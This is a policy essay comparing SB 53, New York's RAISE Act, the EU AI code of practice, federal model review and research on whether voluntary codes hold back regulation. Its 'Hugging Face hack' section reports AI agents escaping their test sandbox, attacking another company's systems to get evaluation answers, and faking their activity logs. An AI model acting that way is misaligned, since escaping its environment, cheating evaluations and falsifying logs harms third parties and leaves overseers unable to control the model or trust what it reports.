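A more direct approach is a statute that requires companies to make promises and keep them. California enacted the first American law of this kind for advanced AI, SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

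California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires each large developer to publish a safety framework, follow it, and review it every year. The framework must explain how the company tests for catastrophic risks, reduces them, uses outside assessors, and protects its model weights. Under the law, a risk is catastrophic if it could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping control.

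SB 53 also requires the company to publish, with each new model, a summary of its risk assessments and any "generally applicable restrictions or conditions on uses". A usage policy would satisfy the second requirement. The law therefore requires companies to tell the public what they forbid, but not to enforce those rules against customers.

The law prohibits "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risks and how the company manages them. For large developers, this includes statements about whether they follow their own frameworks. It exempts statements the company made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. A company would probably violate the law if it announced that it monitored every dangerous test after its engineers had warned that it didn't, but an honest report of a test that later turned out to be faulty might not be a violation.

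Only the state attorney general can sue for penalties, which can't exceed $1 million per violation. That is little compared with what a leading AI company has at stake. If releasing a model a month early were worth $40 million, the company could break its framework, pay the maximum fine for one violation, and still be $39 million ahead. Bad publicity might cost it more than the fine.

The company also decides what most of its framework will require. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, told Fortune (2026) that the law requires companies to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. His group accused OpenAI of the first known violation, saying it had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework called for. OpenAI considered the wording ambiguous and disagreed that the safeguards were necessary. Even an enforceable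 promise needs to be clear, and OpenAI had written the disputed wording itself.

SB 53 lets companies weaken their frameworks if they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its general commitment to pause, which the law required it to explain but did not prevent.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that SB 53 provides no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The law does make whistleblowing safer. A developer can't punish employees responsible for managing serious risks if they report a violation to the attorney general, and large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. These protections may raise the chance of detecting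 violations more than the fines do.

### The Hugging Face hack

The law's first big test came in July 2026. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that OpenAI had switched off its models' usual safety filters to measure how well they could hack. The models broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, apparently looking for the answers to the evaluation. About 700 AI agents took part, according to Mission Local. Hugging Face stopped the attack before OpenAI realised its own models were responsible.

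SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, but California's emergency services office said the hack "did not meet the threshold". Most kinds of reportable incident involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The remaining kind occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

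KQED concludes that this exception covered OpenAI's test. That is debatable, because the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, and OpenAI had designed the test to elicit hacking, not to see whether models would deceive its staff. State officials could still have found that the deception didn't increase catastrophic risk enough to count under the law. A legal definition can be as hard to apply as a vague line in a usage policy.

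On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. The cover page of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53, the statute written for AI companies. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising secure test environments and robust monitoring while failing to follow its own internal policies. He wants a court to order changes and make the company give up its profits from the practices. If he wins, general consumer protection law could bind AI companies more tightly than SB 53 does.

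OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. It said it had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since the hack. SB 53 did not require any company to publish such reports, so OpenAI disclosed more than the law required.

The case also shows what investigators with legal powers can and can't obtain. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. But Bonta accuses the company of answering subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. A subpoena gives the state a right to see records, but the state may still need months in court to get them.

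### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul approved New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 and signed its final version in March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like SB 53, it requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and all frontier developers to publish each new model's intended uses and restrictions, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

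New York's RAISE Act requires companies to report safety incidents within 72 hours, much sooner than California requires. The attorney general can sue over false statements and failures to report, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*, people harmed by a violation can't sue under the act.

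The biggest difference may be a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can make rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). New York could then adjust some requirements without passing another law. That should help with a technology that changes quickly, if the office can recruit people who understand it.

### Europe's code of practice

The European Union's AI Act goes further than either state. Since August 2025, any company that puts a new general-purpose model on the European market has had to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The documentation, which goes to businesses that build on the model and to regulators on request, must include the model's acceptable use policy. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious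 incidents. A model is presumed to fall in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

Companies can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following a code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signatories include Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act.

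This arrangement avoids much of the free riding that affects other voluntary codes. A company can escape the 2026 accord's audits by staying out, but Meta, which did not sign the code, must still obey the AI Act and show by other means that it does. Companies that sign the code get a simpler way to comply and more trust from the regulator.

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose AI models applied for a year before the Commission gained powers to enforce them on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models, restrict or withdraw them from the market, and fine their developers up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. It is too early to know how the Commission will use these powers against a large company that resists.

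### The federal review that companies volunteer for

The federal government has no comparable statute, but it does review new models. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" under which companies give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October analysis in Lawfare, argues that the result works like licensing in practice. A company that has seen the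 government force a rival's best products off the market has a strong reason to volunteer.

The threat makes cooperation likely, but outsiders can't tell what standard a model has to meet. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and more than two dozen other groups, including the conservative Americans for Prosperity and the progressive Public Citizen, asked the president to publish the framework. They accepted that he might need to withhold parts for national security, but warned that sharing the rules only with the largest companies could help those companies influence the government and entrench their position. According to The Information, the administration was still refusing to release details in early November. The review's standards are therefore less transparent than an ordinary usage policy, which anyone can read.

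### What a company can do that a government can't

Anthropic banned new codebreaking research overnight, whereas SB 53 took almost nine months to pass and another three to take effect. The law requires a state department to advise each year on whether to update its definitions, because a threshold based on computing power may soon cover the wrong models.

Companies also know more than legislators and regulators about how people misuse their products. Anthropic saw deceptive campaigns on its service before it rewrote its rules about them, and a legislature would probably have heard about them later, if at all. This advantage is greatest for technical rules, such as Anthropic's requirements for robot arms. A regulator can hire experts, but those experts won't see millions of conversations unless companies share them.

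A company can also enforce a usage policy abroad more easily than a government can enforce a law. OpenAI closed accounts belonging to Russian and Iranian operators whom an American prosecutor would have struggled to bring to court. California can't police a fake review agency in another country, but an AI company can cut the agency off as easily as one in Los Angeles. It can't cut off someone running a downloaded model, though.

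The most distinctive advantage of a private policy in the United States is that it can forbid lawful speech. The First Amendment limits what the government may ban, but it doesn't require a private company to help someone make a video.

Two rulings on California's election laws show the difference between what law and private policy can do. In September 2024, the state banned people from knowingly spreading certain deceptive AI-generated election content in the months before a vote. It allowed parody only with a prominent label. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody advertisement with an imitation of Kamala Harris's voice, sued. The required label would have filled his entire screen. Judge John Mendez blocked most of the law that October, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel", and struck it down in August 2025. He reasoned that the First Amendment protects many false statements about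 politics, and that the state could have used narrower means, such as existing defamation law.

The same month, Mendez struck down a companion law that required large online platforms to remove or label deceptive election content. He based the ruling on Section 230, a federal statute that generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. California therefore couldn't ban Kohls's video or make a website take it down. But an AI company could have refused to produce it, even if Kohls clearly labelled it as a joke.

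Despite these rulings, the law can still restrict some deepfakes. The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Laws that target specific harm to an identifiable person have a better chance in court than broad bans on misleading political speech.

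The government also can't always get round the First Amendment by pressuring companies. In 2024 the Supreme Court held that officials can't coerce private businesses into suppressing speech the government dislikes. The same year, a federal appeals court ruled against parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they define and moderate hate speech and disinformation. An American legislature would therefore struggle to impose, or even closely supervise, some of the rules in usage policies, such as OpenAI's ban on tailored campaign messages.

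This freedom is valuable when a company refuses to help someone deceive voters, but it also lets the company restrict legitimate argument. If California banned a satirist's video, the satirist could go to court, as Kohls did. If an AI company refused to make it, the satirist could only appeal to the company or find another model. A handful of companies supply the best models, so if they all refused the same kind of request, they could keep lawful opinions from many people without any judge reviewing the decision.

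### Regulation under the same four tests

A fair comparison should hold law to the standards of clarity, visibility, consequences and durability that apply to private policies.

| Test | SB 53 | EU AI Act | Federal review under the June order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear? | Partly: firm reporting deadlines, but companies write their own frameworks | Partly: broad duties, with detail in the code | No: the framework is confidential |
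| Can outsiders see compliance? | Partly: published frameworks, but confidential incident reports | Partly: the regulator can demand records that the public can't see | No |
| Does breaking it hurt the company? | A little: up to $1 million per violation | Yes, on paper: up to 3 percent of turnover | Yes: the government can block a release |
| Hard to weaken quietly? | The statute is, but a company's framework is easier to change | Yes: changing the act takes new legislation | No: the administration can change it in private |

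The two statutes do best on durability, because legislatures mostly work in public, but they are not completely secure. In December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency, so a future contract could override part of the law without a vote in the legislature.

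Delay is one of regulation's most serious weaknesses. In September 2026, California passed a law requiring a registry of AI auditors, but the state has until January 2029 to set it up, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). The EU's code of practice arrived more than two months late. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as hiring software, by up to 16 months because the technical standards that companies needed weren't ready.

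Enforcement can also be weak after a law takes effect. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, had the power to summon officials and question them in public, yet she told a hearing in August 2026 that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly outside audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, arguing that a law focused on the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. According to Mission Local, the bill's author, Scott Wiener, believes SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face hack.

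Companies often help shape the laws meant to control them. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the state's legislature originally approved fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The final version cut both by 90 percent. It also dropped a requirement to publish safety plans before releasing a model, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The New York Law Journal (2025) attributes the governor's softer approach partly to aggressive lobbying by technology companies.

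Companies can also gain from strict rules that smaller rivals would struggle to meet. OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025 but asked California to strengthen it after the Hugging Face hack. Fortune quotes an expert who thought this might help prevent a disaster and also protect OpenAI's lead by making it harder for rivals to compete. Outsiders cannot easily separate the two motives. SB 53's revenue threshold reduces the risk to competition by sparing smaller companies its heaviest duties, but those companies may then release a dangerous model with fewer checks.

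## Do voluntary codes hold back regulation?

Canadian chemical companies adopted Responsible Care partly to forestall stricter regulation. Economists have worked out when this strategy should succeed, and political scientists have tested whether voluntary programmes reduce the demand for laws.

### Doing just enough

Campaigning for a law takes work and money. People have to learn how a problem affects them, find out which remedies would work, agree on a strategy and lobby. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998) shows how companies can take advantage of this burden. In its model, companies first decide how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Citizens see the result and decide whether to campaign for a law. If they do, both sides lobby, and the government may require cuts beyond the voluntary ones.

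Suppose, with invented figures, that hotels could spend $30 million on a campaign and win a law against AI-written fake reviews that was worth $100 million to them. If AI companies do nothing, the hotels will campaign and come out $70 million ahead. But suppose the companies voluntarily block enough fake reviews to save the hotels $75 million, and a law would raise those savings to $105 million. The hotels then have no reason to campaign, because the extra $30 million would only cover the cost of the campaign.

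Voluntary action can forestall a law only when campaigning for the law is neither too expensive nor too cheap. If the campaign cost $150 million, the hotels would never start it, and the companies could safely do nothing. If it cost $1 million, the companies would have to offer nearly everything the law would require, so they might prefer to risk the legislature passing it. Companies can forestall a law in more cases if they coordinate, so Maxwell and colleagues favour antitrust rules that let an industry agree on voluntary pollution cuts.

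The hotels in this example end up with $75 million, instead of the $70 million they would have had if they had fought for the law. Voluntary cuts only partly replace the cuts a law would require, so a campaign launched after them would end with stricter protection overall, and the companies have to offer more to prevent it. The companies gain too, because they avoid the lobbying and the strictest rules. Maxwell and colleagues find that everyone gains in this way as long as one side's lobbying has little effect on how well the other side's works.

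In the model, lobbying produces weaker rules than would be best for society, and voluntary action can protect the public even less than those rules would. This can happen even when both sides are better off than they would be after a political fight.

The model also assumes that citizens can see what companies have done and that companies can't undo it, as when they install cleaner equipment in a factory. AI usage policies are much easier to reverse. A company could announce strict enforcement while a bill was before Congress and cut its review team after the bill failed, and the hotels might not find out for years.

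### More pressure, less pollution

Maxwell and colleagues tested part of their theory on releases of 17 toxic chemicals in American states. Total releases fell by 40 percent between 1987 and 1992, though the researchers say no regulation required it. They measured the threat of regulation by the share of each state's residents who belonged to conservation groups, reasoning that organised citizens can campaign more cheaply. States with higher membership had lower releases.

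Heavy pollution might lead people to join conservation groups, which would hide the effect of membership, so the researchers used instrumental variables to correct for this. They also found that the dirtier states, except Montana, were catching up with the cleaner ones. They cautiously suggest that the new public register of toxic releases made it easier for people to organise in states where organising had been difficult.

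Conservation groups can pressure companies without any law, though. *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, a theoretical paper in the Review of Economic Studies, shows that companies may regulate themselves to prevent or end a boycott when no regulator is active. The 33/50 programme, which also targeted 17 toxic chemicals, may have contributed to the later cuts too. A larger gap is that the evidence covers only the first half of the theory. It suggests that companies do more when they expect a law, but it doesn't show that their efforts prevented one.

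### Whose minds do voluntary programmes change?

The other half of the theory is that voluntary action makes people less interested in a law. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz tested this in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2018). Their survey experiments measured how voters, activists and government officials, all of whom can push for environmental rules, responded when companies adopted voluntary environmental programmes. The researchers reached the activists with help from Audubon, an American bird conservation organisation.

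Relatively modest programmes made voters, activists and officials less inclined to seek much stricter government regulation. The effect on activists and officials is more surprising, because they have more reason than voters to ask whether a programme is adequate. Malhotra's explanation, in an article for Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2019), is that voluntary action can signal that companies are trying to solve the problem themselves, so onerous regulation seems unnecessary.

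The effect was strongest when every company in the industry joined. If the same is true of AI, the 2026 accord should be less effective at discouraging legislation because Microsoft and Amazon did not join. Companies that want to forestall a law therefore have a second reason to dislike free riders, which weaken the industry's case that the problem is under control.

These experiments are better evidence of cause and effect than a comparison of states, but they measure opinions and not laws. A senator who cares slightly less about a bill may still vote for it. The experiments also concerned environmental programmes, and people may trust AI companies more or less than they trust polluters.

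### When a voluntary step leads to a stricter law

Voluntary action can also encourage regulation. Thomas Lyon, one of the economists behind the model, describes such a case in the magazine Regulation (2003). In 1987 an international treaty, the Montreal Protocol, called for a 50 percent cut by 1999 in production of CFCs, refrigerants that damage the ozone layer. After stronger evidence of the damage appeared in March 1988, DuPont, the world's largest producer, volunteered to stop making CFCs completely by 1999. Governments tightened the treaty in June 1990 to phase out CFCs by 2000, and many people credited DuPont's decision with encouraging the change.

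DuPont had shown that replacing CFCs was affordable, which was more convincing than a lobbyist's assurance. It also stood to gain from the switch, because its CFC patents had expired, its profit margins on CFCs were low, and it had a large lead in developing the substitutes that its rivals' customers would now need.

The DuPont case suggests that the motive for a voluntary promise depends on who makes it. An industry acting together usually wants to avoid a law, while a company that moves ahead of its rivals may want a law that makes them follow. Lyon warns that the resulting law can still be bad if regulators care more about helping that company than about the public.

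Lyon is more critical of voluntary programmes run by governments, which he says tend to appear when a regulatory threat has already failed. In early 1993, for example, the Clinton administration proposed an energy tax to limit climate change, gave up by June after fierce opposition, and later that year offered subsidies and voluntary programmes instead. According to Lyon, companies that expect this outcome have more reason to fight the original proposal, because defeating it brings them a favourable programme in place of a costly rule.

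### From licensing to an accord

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the Senate in May 2023 for a federal agency that would license powerful AI models. Two months later, OpenAI and six other companies signed the first White House commitments. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a licensing system that September, but Congress did not enact it.

By 2025 Congress was considering how to stop states from regulating AI. In May, the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing many state AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the moratorium. The president's order against state laws followed in December. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would override state AI laws for three years. A safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of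 advanced AI, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports.

AI companies and their backers spent heavily to influence these debates, though not all on the same side. OpenAI's federal lobbying expenses rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024. In 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a political group with more than $100 million that opposed a patchwork of state rules. Anthropic gave $20 million in 2026 to a rival group that supports AI safeguards.

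A federal law looked possible in early September 2026. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a bill within a week. The negotiators wanted to give AI companies a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The commerce secretary could have asked companies to prove they were taking those steps, according to *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the draft would also have let the government block unsafe models and override state laws.

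Senate talks on AI safety had stalled by the morning of 29 September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). The companies signed the accord later that day, so the signing can't have caused the stall, although senators may have known that some kind of pledge was coming. The talks also faced other obstacles, since the midterm elections were near and President Trump opposed regulation, as Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) noted two weeks earlier.

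On the day of the accord, Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass a different bill by unanimous consent. It would have created an AI Safety Board with enforceable standards and required companies to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. Senator Ted Cruz blocked it. His reasons, as reported in Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), did not depend on the accord: he thought the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much power, and he wanted federal standards to deal with the patchwork of state laws.

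The House speaker, Mike Johnson, came closer to using the accord as a substitute for legislation. He praised the industry's "statement of principles" and its layers of internal and external review, but did not commit to writing a bill. When reporters asked Trump why companies should be trusted to regulate themselves, he answered, "Because they're outstanding people." Duball interpreted the outcome as the United States sticking with self-regulation.

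This is decent evidence that politicians use voluntary promises to defend inaction, but weak evidence that the promises cause it. Johnson and Trump might have opposed a law just as firmly without an accord. In that respect, the accord resembles Lyon's government programmes, which take the place of a proposal that has failed. The accord also hasn't ended the debate. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) says a federal standard is possible now that Democrats are due to control both chambers of Congress from January 2027.

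### Companies that ask for laws

OpenAI published its own plan for a federal law in June 2026. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), an analysis for the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, examines the plan in detail. OpenAI argued that the world needs "more than voluntary commitments" and proposed mandatory government evaluations before release, annual outside audits and public reports. Under its approach, which it called "reverse federalism", Congress would adopt the safety rules that states had already developed, then stop states from regulating the same risks.

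The plan also treats voluntary practice as a foundation for law, listing the White House commitments and companies' existing work with government testers among the building blocks. California offers a good precedent. Its SB 53 legally requires safety frameworks, which leading developers had already been publishing voluntarily. A legislature that starts from a tested practice can see what it costs and where it fails. Khan considers public reporting the part of OpenAI's plan that Congress could enact most quickly, because companies' reports and existing laws already provide templates.

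But a law based on what companies already do may also reflect their priorities. OpenAI's plan covers catastrophic risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. Khan points out that it omits fraud, privacy and discrimination, so the hotels in our example would gain nothing from it.

Under the plan's strongest requirement, the government would have to evaluate each new model, but it couldn't block a release, and a company could go ahead if the evaluators missed their deadline. Eight days later, Anthropic proposed a stricter system, modelled on aviation safety, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests.

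Khan's main worry is that Congress could override state laws before a federal system is ready to replace them. Congress could do so with a single vote, but the government would need years to develop ways of measuring some of the risks and to build up a supply of qualified auditors. If Congress acted too early, SB 53 could lose much of its force with no working federal system in its place. A request for federal regulation can therefore reduce regulation for a time, even if the company making it is sincere.

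OpenAI has been willing to support a bill as well as its own plan. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI was the company most supportive of the bipartisan Senate talks in September. That makes it harder to dismiss its plan as a tactic to avoid any law. But the Senate draft would have overridden state laws, so OpenAI's support doesn't show whether it would accept strict federal rules without that benefit.

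### The threat that codes need and weaken

Companies' voluntary efforts may make a law less likely, although companies seem to make more effort when they expect one. For example, toxic releases were lower where citizens were better organised, and social media companies reviewed hate speech complaints much faster while European governments were threatening to legislate. But Short and Toffel's study suggests that regular inspections make companies' promises more reliable than explicit threats do.

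The evidence for the second part comes mainly from what people said in Malhotra and colleagues' experiments. It is a weaker guide to legislation, because researchers can't easily observe laws that were never passed.

Lyon thinks this dilemma is less serious than it looks. If a voluntary code doesn't work well enough, citizens can still campaign for a law, with the money and energy they saved by not campaigning earlier. That is reasonable if they notice the problem and can organise as easily as before. But suppose the hotels' coalition has broken up, and rebuilding it would raise the cost of a campaign from $30 million to $50 million. The AI companies could then reduce their protection from $75 million to about $55 million before the hotels had reason to act. The harm also continues while everyone waits to see whether the code works.

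A law that is already in force avoids part of the problem, because a successful code doesn't repeal it. Europe's code of practice for AI accompanies such a law. Where no law exists, a government can give companies a reason to want one. Lyon describes how the Bush administration promised that companies cutting greenhouse gases early would receive credit if cuts became compulsory. The credits would be worthless without a law, so companies that expected to earn them stood to gain if one passed.

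Congress could similarly promise that audits completed under the 2026 accord would count towards a future legal requirement. Companies that had paid for serious audits would then have less to fear from a law, and they would have more to gain if it made their rivals do the same. But Lyon warns that companies could claim credit for cuts they would have made anyway. An AI company could likewise hire a lenient auditor early and ask for credit later, unless the government decided in advance which audits would qualify.
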